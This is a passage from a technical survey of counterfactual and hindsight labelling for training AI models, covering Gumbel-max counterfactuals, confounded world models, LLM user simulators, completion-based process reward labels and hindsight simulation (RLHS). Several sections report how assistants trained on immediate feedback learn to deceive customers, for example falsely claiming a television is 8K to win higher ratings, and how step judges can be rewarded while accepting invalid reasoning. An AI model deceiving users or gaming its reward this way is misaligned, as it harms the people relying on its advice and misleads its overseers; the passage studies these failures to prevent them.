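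Hindsight can also supply more realistic starting points. Buesing and colleagues used a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, that hides each square with 90% probability at every step. Their learned generator of starting boards often produced unsolvable puzzles, so policies performed very differently on them than on real boards. When a model instead inferred the board from a full 50-step record of real play, evaluation in simulation became accurate. Policies trained on alternative runs from these inferred boards also outperformed policies trained on generated boards.

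The equivalent for an assistant would be to infer the user from a real conversation and simulate other replies to the same user. But Buesing and colleagues supplied the true rules of the game and let the inference model see the hidden boards during training, and nobody has the equivalent information about real users.

### When the two answers coincide

An agent edits a program and the tests fail. The developer restores the files, applies a different edit, and the tests pass. If nothing in this process is random, the second run shows both what the other edit does and what it would have done in the original case. The developer doesn't have to infer any hidden conditions, because restoring the files restored them all. *Do-JEPA* uses simulators this way, saving the full state and running it forward once with the action under study and once with a reference action.

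This needs a snapshot of everything that affects the outcome, including files, databases and clocks, and a continuation policy that makes no random choices. A language model that samples its text adds randomness even if the environment is deterministic.

An exact snapshot can contain information that the policy doesn't observe. If it stores the simulated user's type, restoring it brings back the same user, and the comparison comes out 1 to 0 for that user. To get the value of an action given only what the policy observes, the developer has to average over many snapshots with the same observations, or resample the hidden information before each run.

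Even with the random numbers saved, "the same luck" can be ambiguous. In the game 2048, a new tile appears in a random empty square after every move. Different moves can leave different squares empty, so the program needs a rule for turning the same random number into a tile, and the choice of rule can change the counterfactual.

### Gumbel-max models

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show how much depends on that rule. Their example has four possible outcomes and two actions:

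| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose a program divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per outcome, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, with each interval as long as its outcome's probability. It then draws a number from that range and returns the outcome whose interval contains it. The action taken led to outcome 2, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, the same number gives outcome 3. If a second program orders the intervals 1, 2, 4, 3, the same number gives outcome 4. Both programs produce every outcome with the correct frequency under both actions, so no amount of data can show which one matches the world.

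Outcome 3 is a strange answer, since the alternative makes it less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability: the outcome may switch from $i$ to $j$ only if the probability of $j$ grew by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. A Gumbel-max model meets this condition. It picks

$$Y = \arg\max_j\,\big(\log p_j + g_j\big)$$

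where the $g_j$ are independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. This reproduces the probabilities $p_j$ exactly. For a counterfactual, one infers values of $g_j$ that fit the observed outcome, keeps them fixed, and swaps in the alternative's probabilities. In the example, the outcome stays at 2 about 77% of the time and becomes 4 the other 23%.

Stability is plausible, but data can't confirm it, and it is sometimes wrong. For the two types of user, a model that includes only the success rates gives A and B the same rate, 0.5. Swapping A for B therefore changes no probabilities, and under stability the same noise gives the same result. If A failed, the model predicts that B would have failed too, but B would actually have succeeded. Adding the user's type as a variable fixes this, but someone has to know that the types exist.

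Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) apply the method to text in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and sampling is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each score and choosing the token with the highest total. Given a sentence, their algorithm infers noise that could have produced it, then runs an altered model with the same noise.

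They tried this on a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome. Of the 75 sentences they tested, 54.6% then mentioned Rome as the location and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and the founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

The same technique could estimate what a simulated user would have answered to a different reply. It holds the sampler's noise fixed at each position in the text, which isn't the same as holding a person fixed. Once the two conversations diverge, the noise used for the twelfth token in one may apply to an unrelated sentence in the other. The result is a counterfactual about the simulator, and applying it to a real user assumes that the person's behavior varies in the way the noise does.

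Simulating both actions with the same noise reduces the number of runs needed, but it also changes what a binary label means. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compares whole models rather than actions, but the same arithmetic applies. In a simple case, one random draw determines whether an action succeeds, with a 50% chance for A and 40% for B. The table shows what happens in single pairs of runs.

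| | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Labels that favor A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate noise | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Shared noise, with stability | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The average gap is ten points with either shared or independent noise, and sharing noise saved up to 75% of the samples in experiments by Corvelo Benz and colleagues. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the labels would give a modest preference with independent noise and near-certainty with shared noise. Their paper also gives an example in which the ranking of three models by win rate changes with the kind of noise. Shared noise is therefore safest when the developer stores average outcomes, and riskier when each pair of runs becomes a label.

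### World models fitted to confounded records

Even the interventional interpretation requires a simulator that responds to actions as the world does. Exact program code does this by construction. A world model learned from records may not, because whoever chose the recorded actions may have acted on a confounder, a factor that also affected the outcome but is missing from the model's data.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a minimal example. A hidden coin shows 0 or 1, and the demonstrator sees it and picks the matching action. The outcome equals the action in one environment, while in another it equals the coin regardless of the action. Both environments produce the same records, with action and outcome both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, so more records of this kind won't help tell them apart. But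 setting the action to 1 always produces an outcome of 1 in the first environment and does so only half the time in the second.

Oberst and Sontag use a simulated hospital to show how omitting variables can produce a harmful policy. They generated 1,000 records of sepsis patients, treated by a near-optimal policy that had access to blood glucose and diabetes status. They then fitted a model to the records with both variables removed, and trained a new treatment policy on that model. Patients leave the hospital when all their vital signs, including glucose, are normal and treatment has stopped. In the fitted model, stopping treatment reliably led to discharge whenever the three remaining vital signs were normal. The new policy therefore stopped treating patients whose glucose was dangerously low.

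This policy scored higher than the original one both in fresh runs of the fitted model and in Gumbel-max counterfactuals, but it did worse in the true simulator. The counterfactuals did help to find the fault. Oberst and Sontag picked out the 10% of patients who had died but whom the model predicted the new policy would have saved. One of these records revealed the mistake once the glucose readings were put back.

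To prevent confounding, *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) requires that the recorded actions depend only on the world model's inputs and independent randomness. An autopilot that steers from the same camera as the model, with some random exploration, meets this condition, but a skipper who feels a current the camera doesn't show and steers against it violates it. The records must also cover the actions in question. Gaps in coverage are visible in the data, but ordinary records can't confirm that no hidden factor influenced the actions.

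By this standard, an agent's own records are usually safer than those of human experts, if the world model gets everything the agent had in its context. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) shows that leaving out part of the observation to save computation is enough to cause confounding.

Low prediction error on held-out records doesn't show that a model predicts the effects of actions correctly, since those records contain the same confounding. *AnyGoal* (2026) uses a more informative check. It holds the state fixed, changes only the action given to the world model, and measures how much the prediction changes. For models trained on expert behavior, predictions changed less in states where the expert nearly always took the same action. A small change doesn't prove that the model is wrong, since some actions don't affect the outcome.

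Actions chosen at random provide better evidence. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies records in which users' hidden states influenced which language model they chose. In that setting, randomized trials and simulated outputs are together enough to identify the right answer, and the records only make the estimate more precise. For a single decision point, a tester can get equivalent evidence by restoring the situation in the real environment and carrying out the other action, as in WM-PPO, a method for training agents with a learned world model.

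### User simulators that change the user

A related problem can arise when a language model simulates a user, even if the developer assigns the actions at random. The model infers whatever the prompt leaves unspecified, using the action as evidence.

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the normal price. Raising the stated price also raised the price the simulated shopper reported paying last time and the price of the competing product. These prices do move together in real markets, but an experiment should change only one of them. As prices rose, about 1,000 human participants bought less, while the simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less.

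Gui and Toubia trace this to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $5" can mean that someone set the price to $5 or that it happens to be $5, and under the second reading the price is evidence about the store and the market.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, find the same effect in conversations. Write $L$ for the traits stated in the prompt, $x$ for the user's unstated traits and $a$ for the assistant's behavior. The simulator's average outcome is then

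$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a, L] = \sum_x \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a, x, L]\;P(x \mid a, L)$$

In an experiment on real people, the last factor is $P(x \mid L)$ because the assistant's action can't change who the user was beforehand. But given the same prompt from a 30-year-old man, a simulation may portray him as a serious athlete if the assistant gives technical fitness advice, and as someone who rarely exercises if the advice is general.

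The effect on a preference label can be large. Suppose A is a technical reply that works only for experts, B is a plain reply that works only for non-experts, and half of real users are experts. Both replies have a true success rate of 0.5. If the simulator plays an expert 80% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.5. With 64 runs per reply, this false gap would pass the significance test from the previous section about 98% of the time.

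Lin and colleagues test whether the two branches simulate the same person by asking the simulated user about things the assistant's behavior couldn't have changed, such as race, political party, or whether the user had already heard of the book being discussed. If the answers differ by more than sampling noise, the branches simulate different people. Most of the models they tested showed such differences.

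The obvious remedy is to describe the user in more detail before either reply appears and use the same description in both branches, but the choice of details matters a lot. Lin and colleagues found that adding general demographics sometimes increased the difference, while task-related details usually reduced it, though not for every model. Gui and Toubia found that added detail can have a side effect. Once the prompt mentioned a competitor's price, simulated buyers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it was no more expensive.

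Gui and Toubia get better results by telling the model that the price was drawn at random and asking it to predict what the customer does. This reduced the error for every model they tried, by between 1% and over 60%. In a model fine-tuned on human answers, the average error in purchase probability fell from 0.134 to 0.113. A developer could also tell a user simulator that the assistant's reply was chosen at random, but Gui and Toubia tested single purchase decisions, so the benefit in a long conversation is uncertain.

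### Summed reward and regret

When people compare two stretches of behavior, training methods have to assume what the comparison measures. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, set out three possibilities. The most common assumption is that people prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards. Another is that they prefer the one with less regret, here measured against optimal play and added up over the steps:

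$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^{*}(s) - Q^{*}(s,a)$$

where the stars mean that all later choices are optimal. The remaining one is change in expected return: the rewards collected, plus the value of the final state, minus the value of the starting state.

In their examples, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose two drivers each start three moves from the goal. The first goes two moves the wrong way and picks up a coin, scoring −1. The second goes two moves toward the goal, scoring −2. Summed reward favors the first driver. But that driver is now five moves from the goal and can still earn 45 points, while the second is one move away and can still earn 49. Adding these to their scores gives totals of 44 and 47. The best possible total is 47, so the first driver has a regret of 3 and the second has none.

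Regret and change in expected return agree whenever actions have predictable results, but they can differ when luck is involved. If a driver enters a tunnel with a random exit and happens to come out beside the goal, the expected return rises, even though entering the tunnel may have been a bad decision.

A consequence-based label can match any of these, depending on how the developer makes it:

- Runs that stop after a fixed number of steps, with no estimate of what comes later, measure summed reward. Yang and colleagues' ten-decision runs in 2048 are like this, so a move that pays off at the fifteenth decision gets no credit for it.
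- A single run per action, with an estimate of the final state's value added, is close to change in expected return and includes the luck of that run.
- The average over many such runs removes the luck. What remains is the advantage, which is regret with the sign reversed, except that the continuation policy takes the place of optimal play.

The reward model needs to match the label. An action value already includes the rewards expected to follow, so it shouldn't be added up again over later steps. If a reward model gave the vehicle the full action value at every move, the vehicle would get almost 50 points per move by circling near the goal, and would stop getting points once it reached the goal.

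People may also judge simulated runs by a different standard than the training method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shifted participants toward judging by summed reward or regret by showing them the relevant numbers or training them. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker and less consistent effect.

### What the trained model learns

None of the common training methods requires the model to predict consequences. If a person guesses the winners and a simulator picks the same ones after running 64 trials, DPO gets identical training data and produces the same model. Anything the model learns about consequences has to come from the pattern of winners across situations.

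A model might predict the labels just by memorizing which kinds of action tend to win. It would then fail when the usual winner is wrong, whereas a model that works out what each action leads to can choose well in situations it has never seen. Yang and colleagues found gains in games outside the training set, which is evidence against pure memorization of positions. But general habits that suit many games, such as keeping options open, could also explain those gains.

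A more direct test would be to change one fact so that the other action becomes better, and leave everything else the same. In the television example, the tester could edit the specification sheet so that one of the sets is 8K. A model whose choices depend on consequences should now recommend that set, while a model that has learned to prefer admissions of bad news will still answer that the shop has none. This is close to the *AnyGoal* check, but applied to a policy instead of a world model. Another test is to ask for the probable outcomes of both the winning and losing actions and compare the answers with new runs.

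These tests concern interventions. To test for counterfactual reasoning, the tester can describe the two types of user and ask for the probability that B will succeed with a new user, and then for the probability that B would have succeeded with a user for whom A has just failed. The correct answers are 0.5 and 1. The tester should put the same questions to the model before training and to a copy trained on shuffled labels, because a capable language model may answer both correctly without the preference labels.

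## Labelling reasoning steps by how their continuations end

When a language model solves a math problem, only more of its own text follows each reasoning step. The model can therefore act as its own simulator, producing exactly the kind of text it would really have written. To label a step, a developer stops the solution after it, samples several completions, and checks their final answers against the known answer. The share of correct answers estimates the action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The continuation policy $\pi$ is the model that writes the completions. Papers on this method call it the completer.

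### Two steps with eight completions each

One example problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5. The answer is 60. Candidate step A is "50 are divisible by 2, 20 by 5 and 10 by both." Candidate step B is "50 are divisible by 2 and 20 by 5, which makes 70." Step B counts the multiples of 10 twice.

Suppose the model completes each step eight times. Seven completions of A reach 60, and one contains an error. Six completions of B reach 70, and the other two correct the double counting by subtracting 10.

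| | Correct completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step A (right) | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Step B (wrong) | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |

The soft label is the share of correct completions, and comparing the two shares gives a preference for A. The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds, on the reasoning that one success proves the answer can still be reached, but here that rule labels the wrong step as correct.

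Extra completions make this problem worse. If each completion has a 10% chance of repairing a wrong step, the hard label is wrong 34% of the time with four completions, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. But using too few completions penalizes difficult steps. A correct step from which the model succeeds 20% of the time gets a 0 in 41% of cases with four completions and 17% with eight. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models this process and concludes that positive labels are least reliable when they rest on only a few successes.

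Developers mostly use the labels to train a process reward model, which reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. An outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. Developers can use the step scores to pick the best of several solutions, or as a reward after every step in reinforcement learning.

### From human labels to tree search

Early process reward models learned from human labels. The best-known dataset, PRM800K (2023), contains human labels for individual steps in solutions to competition problems. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced these with labels derived from completions. A 7-billion-parameter model completed the solution from each step eight times, which produced hard labels for the steps in about 440,000 solutions.

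They then used the resulting reward model to train another 7B model, Mistral. Mistral's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step scores added about two points on each. Wang and colleagues also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the automatic labels. With four completions, 86% of the hard labels were right. Label accuracy fell as they added more completions, which they attributed to false positives.

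Running completions from every step takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses an algorithm called OmegaPRM to look only for the first error. In a 16-step solution, it starts with eight completions from step 8. It then searches the second half if any succeeds and the first half if none does. Four rounds take 32 completions, while checking all 16 steps would take 128. It also stores the completions in a tree and searches the wrong ones for errors, beginning with those that failed from points where the model usually succeeds. OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels with the same amount of computation that the older method used to produce 200,000.

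The halving relies on every check being right. If one completion from step 8 repairs an error made at step 5, the search moves to the steps after 8 and can no longer find that error.

Luo and colleagues had Google's Gemini Pro generate 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, then chose each answer by a vote weighted with the trained reward model. This solved 69.4% of the problems. In their abstract, they compare this with 51% for Gemini Pro alone, but an unweighted vote already gets 67.2%, and weighting with a reward model trained on PRM800K gets 67.6%.

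### Completion labels against human and model judgements

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once using completions and once by asking a 72B language model to judge each step. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, and a third on 264,000 samples from PRM800K.

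The test was *ProcessBench*, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built from 3,400 model-written solutions. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one, and a solution was kept only if three experts agreed, out of at most five. A model has to find that step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones.

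| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Completion labels did best on grade-school problems and very badly on the two Olympiad-level sets. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on them identified 41.3% of the flawless solutions, while the model trained on the judge's labels identified 97.1%. This would be expected if the completer often failed after correct steps and those steps were therefore labelled wrong. The human labels cover different solutions, so the completion labels are more directly comparable with the judge's.

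The order reversed when Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to pick one of eight solutions and checked only the final answer. Average accuracy was 65.9% with completion labels, 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels. These differences are small, and majority voting beat all three with 66.2%. The reversal still makes sense, because completions measure the chance of a correct final answer, which is what a reward model needs to predict in this test.

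The type of label also affects how to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. With human or judge labels, the product or minimum of the step scores works well. With completion labels, Zhang and colleagues got better results from the last step's score alone. Each completion-based score already predicts whether the final answer will be correct, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk many times.

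In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the labels themselves, rather than models trained on them, with human verdicts from PRM800K. They produced the labels with seven completers. The hard labels matched the human ones 61% to 67% of the time, far below the 86% that Wang and colleagues found on easier problems.

### Rescued steps, failed steps and lucky answers

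A completion can rescue a wrong step by correcting it later, as two of the completions of step B did. Xie and colleagues give an example in which a solution factors 10101 into 3, 7 and 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A reward model trained on plain completion labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. One can find rescues in the data by looking for successful completions that take back the step. The success rate often drops at the error without reaching zero, so the first step with no successes comes after the error. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared completion labels with the human labels in *ProcessBench* and found that these late labels usually fall close to the true error. When the completer is capable, the late labels are concentrated on questions it usually solves.

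When a continuation corrects a mistaken step, whether the step's high label is wrong depends on what the label is for. A mistake that the policy reliably corrects does have a high action value, but a reward model meant to find errors should still give it a low score.

The opposite error happens when the completer fails after a correct step. In another of Xie and colleagues' examples, a solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. The same reward model scores that step 40.3, but scores the later steps, which all depend on the conversion, 67.4, 69.7 and 91.3. In raw labels, this error appears as a step with no successes followed by a step with some. A low success rate on the bare question is another sign, and Ding and colleagues found that labels that place the error too early are concentrated on such questions. If the completer succeeds 25% of the time from every point in a flawless ten-step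 solution, each step has a 10% chance of all eight continuations failing. The chance that at least one correct step gets a hard label of 0 is then about 65%.

Invalid reasoning can also lead to the correct answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Every continuation of that step can succeed without correcting the error, so the outcomes look the same as those after a valid step. The error is found only when a person or a model reads the step and disagrees with its high label.

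Correct answers to hard problems often come from solutions with a wrong step. Among the solutions with correct final answers that Zheng and colleagues collected, 3.5% had a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models available in 2024, so current rates may be quite different. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on only the solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step. A reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 3.8% of them on average, while one trained from the same starting model on PRM800K located it in 38.2%.

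### A different continuation policy gives a different label

A step's success rate depends on which model finishes the solution, but its validity doesn't. Suppose a weak and a strong model each complete the same two steps eight times.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after the right step | 20% | 95% |
| Success rate after the wrong step | 5% | 60% |
| Chance that the right step gets a hard label of 1 | 83% | nearly 100% |
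| Chance that the wrong step gets a hard label of 1 | 34% | 99.9% |

The strong model repairs the wrong step so often that its hard labels no longer separate the two. Its soft labels still do.

A stronger completer doesn't always produce better labels. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels on GSM8K. But in Xie and colleagues' test, labels from a math model with 1.5 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.698 against human labels, while labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.549. Discounting completions that corrected the step raised the general model's score by 0.131 and the math model's by only 0.033, so such corrections probably explain much of the difference.

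The preference between two steps can also reverse as the model improves. Suppose one step sets up an equation and the other starts listing cases. A model that is poor at algebra might succeed in three of eight completions after the equation and six of eight after the list. A better model might succeed in all eight after the equation and six after the list. Each preference is right for the model that produced it, but training the better model on the weaker model's label would push it toward its worse option.

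*Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends deliberately choosing a continuation policy, called a "prover", that differs from the policy in training. The method rewards each step by its advantage under the prover. The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak, because one that always succeeds or always fails gives every step an advantage of zero.

Wang and colleagues' results give some evidence about reusing old labels on an improved model. Before reinforcement learning, their reward model picked the right answer from 256 solutions on 37.3% of 500 MATH problems, against 35.1% for majority voting. After they used it to train the model that writes the solutions, it scored 41.1% and voting scored 42.3%. On GSM8K it stayed ahead of voting. They suggest that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved model. But their outcome reward model, whose labels need no completions,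 also went from 1.3 points ahead of voting on MATH to 1.0 point behind, so the change of continuation policy can't be the whole explanation. The improved model's solutions may have looked less like the reward model's training data.

According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), one advantage of human step labels is that they don't tie the reward model to one policy. The labelled solutions can still go out of date. Wang and colleagues think PRM800K did worse on MATH than their own data partly because its solutions came from GPT-4, while theirs came from Llama models.

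When the policy improves, a developer can keep the problems, the steps and any direct verdicts on whether a step is valid, but should treat the success rates as provisional. To see how many labels have changed, the developer can generate new completions from 500 stored steps with the new model, which takes 4,000 completions at eight per step.

### Adding a direct judgement of the step

Completions and judges make different mistakes, so several groups have combined them. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the completions and the 72B judge placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these clearly beat one trained on all the completion labels, but only matched one trained on all the judge's labels. In that experiment, adding completions to the judge reduced the training data needed but didn't improve accuracy. It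 also didn't save any labelling, since every solution needed both kinds of label before filtering.

They then applied the filter to 3 million samples and trained on the 1.5 million that passed. The resulting 7B model scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, while the judge scored 61.2 when asked to find the errors directly. The model also located the error in 53.9% of the solutions with correct answers but invalid reasoning. Agreement between the two methods may therefore provide information that the judge alone does not, but the larger dataset could account for some of the gain.

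Xie and colleagues give the judge a narrower task. A 7B model reads each successful completion and decides whether a later step corrected the step being tested. If one did, the completion counts as a failure. This raised the average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3 with the same 128,000 solutions, so the gain comes from the labels, not extra data.

That check can't help with correct steps from which the completer failed to reach the right answer. For these, Xie and colleagues use the reward model's scores to revise its training labels. Wherever the score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts again with a lower threshold. Three rounds brought the F1 to 57.4. The method relies on most labels being right at the start, since a model that has learned a common error would repeat it in the new labels.

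Ding and colleagues label steps without an outside judge by dividing a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the bare question and capping the result at 1. If the completer solves a question 25% of the time and succeeds in two of eight completions after a step, the step gets a 1 because it hasn't lowered the success rate. They apply this to the steps near the first apparent error and drop questions that the completer rarely solves. The abstract reports a rise from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of an untrained model acting as a judge, so the difference isn't the gain over plain completion labels.

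All the reward models in this table have about 7 billion parameters.

| Labels | Training samples | Average F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 128,000 | 30.4 | Xie and colleagues |
| Completions, rescues discounted | 128,000 | 44.3 | Xie and colleagues |
| The same, with repeated relabelling | 128,000 | 57.4 | Xie and colleagues |
| Completions, adjusted for the completer's ability | 197,000 | 59.1 | Ding and colleagues |
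| Completions and judge in agreement | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | Zhang and colleagues |

It is unclear whether to train on soft or hard labels. Luo and colleagues found that soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy on individual steps, against 63.3% for hard labels and 64.2% for pairwise preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that the two performed similarly before filtering, but that hard labels were clearly better afterwards.

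The filtered model still had the best overall score for finding errors in a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), although the new method beat it by 4.2 points on MATH. But a strong judge may not need completions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 in Zhang and colleagues' test just by reading the solutions, while their own 72B reward model scored 78.3. A developer with a strong reasoning model should probably try using it this way first to decide whether a step is valid. Completions are still the more direct way to find out how likely a particular policy is to finish correctly.

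Another way to combine the two is to train the judge on outcomes. *StepWiser* (2025) uses step labels derived from final answers to train a judge that reasons in text before giving its verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. Its judge gives a verdict on every step, then predicts whether the final answer is correct, and is rewarded only for that prediction. The hope is that checking the steps is the best way to predict whether the answer is correct. On problems where invalid reasoning often reaches the correct answer, the validity of the steps is a weak predictor, and a judge can earn the full reward while accepting an invalid step.

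## Showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge

The value of advice depends on what a person does with it and how that turns out. Someone who rates advice right after a conversation can give only foresight feedback, which relies on a prediction of the outcome, and the conversation can distort that prediction. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), Liang and colleagues simulate the person's decision and its result, and show both to the evaluator before the evaluator states a preference.

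### Foresight and hindsight values

Write $z$ for the person's state of mind when the conversation ends, including what they now believe about the products. Write $s$ for the actual state of the world, including the products' real features. The person then acts from step 0 to step $N$. With a reward $r_t$ at each step and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the result is worth

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^t r_t$$

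Let $EU(s,z)$ be the average of $U$ for a person who starts from state of mind $z$ in a world in state $s$. The foresight value and the hindsight value differ only in where $s$ comes from:

$$V_{\text{fore}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hind}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Here $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is the person's own belief about the world and $P^W$ is the simulator's. Both formulas contain $EU(s,z)$, because what customers believe affects what they buy. In the foresight value, $z$ also determines how good the person expects the purchase to be. An assistant trained on that value can therefore raise its score by making people more optimistic, even if they end up worse off. It can't raise the hindsight value this way, as long as the prompt that generates the outcome leaves out the conversation.

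In the television example, a suitable purchase scores 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If a false claim makes the customer 90% sure that a set is 8K and they buy it, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The honest reply leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so a foresight label ranks the lie higher. A simulator that has the specification sheet scores the purchase −1, so the resulting label ranks the honest reply higher.

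The simulator doesn't have to be that well informed. If it has no sheet and uses a base rate of one 8K set in five, it scores the purchase at 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. That number is wrong, but the honest reply still scores higher, and the assistant can't change the base rate by being persuasive. This is why Liang and colleagues argue that the outcomes can even come from the assistant's own model.

In practice, the simulation needs two prompts. The first predicts what the customer decides and has to include the conversation. The second predicts how the decision turns out and should include the decision but not what the assistant said about it. If a developer simulates both in one prompt, a confident claim about 8K resolution may lead the model to describe the customer enjoying an 8K picture at home.

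### How far ahead to simulate

Some advice takes years to pay off, and every simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after step $N$ changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. This is the largest difference that all the later rewards together could make. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward range of 1, the limit is 9 at $N = 0$, about 1.09 at $N = 20$ and about 0.05 at $N = 50$.

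Suppose the total values of two outcomes differ by 1. An evaluator who follows the Bradley–Terry model would pick the better one 73% of the time. If the simulation stops at $N = 20$, that probability could be anywhere from 48% to 89%, so the label might be no better than a coin toss. At $N = 50$, it is between 72% and 74%.

The formula bounds the error from stopping early but doesn't account for errors in the simulator. If the simulator overrates one option by 0.05 at every step, it adds an error of about 0.45 to the comparison at $N = 20$ and 0.50 at $N = 50$. Simulating further ahead removes nearly all the error from stopping early but slightly increases the error from the simulator.

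### Three advice settings

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. For shopping, they collected 10,000 training pairs for each of two assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each product has eight features that the customer can't see, and sometimes the price is hidden too. The shop's data may have gaps, such as a television with no stated resolution.

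A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer. It talks to the chatbots of two shops, buys one of three options or nothing in each, and then picks the shop with the better service. Each candidate action is therefore a whole conversation rather than a single reply. In the baseline, the model picks a shop immediately after the conversations. Under partial hindsight, it first learns whether the item it bought has the required feature, but nothing about the items it didn't buy. Liang and colleagues also tried oracle hindsight, which reveals everything.

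Training Llama-2-7B with PPO on labels from immediate feedback raised the average satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered average utility to −0.71. Since the lowest possible utility is −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed, and would have been better off not shopping there. With labels from partial hindsight, average utility was 0.18.

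Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO than with DPO. This is expected if the labels contain a systematic mistake, because PPO keeps moving toward outputs the reward model overrates, while DPO learns from a fixed dataset. Partial hindsight reduced the gap between ratings and utility with both methods.

Liang and colleagues also took models trained only on shopping conversations and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models often answer with common misconceptions. Hindsight training raised accuracy compared with the original model, while training on immediate feedback lowered it. The hindsight models also did better than the baselines on two other benchmarks, HaluEval and TrustLLM. Training on shopping conversations thus seems to have changed the models' more general tendency to make things up.

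A model produced all of these labels, so Liang and colleagues compared its preferences with people's. In ten scenarios, with 30 participants each, the model's preferred shop matched the majority's every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because a model that matched the majority in only 74% of scenarios would still match it in all ten about one time in twenty.

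### Two hundred shoppers

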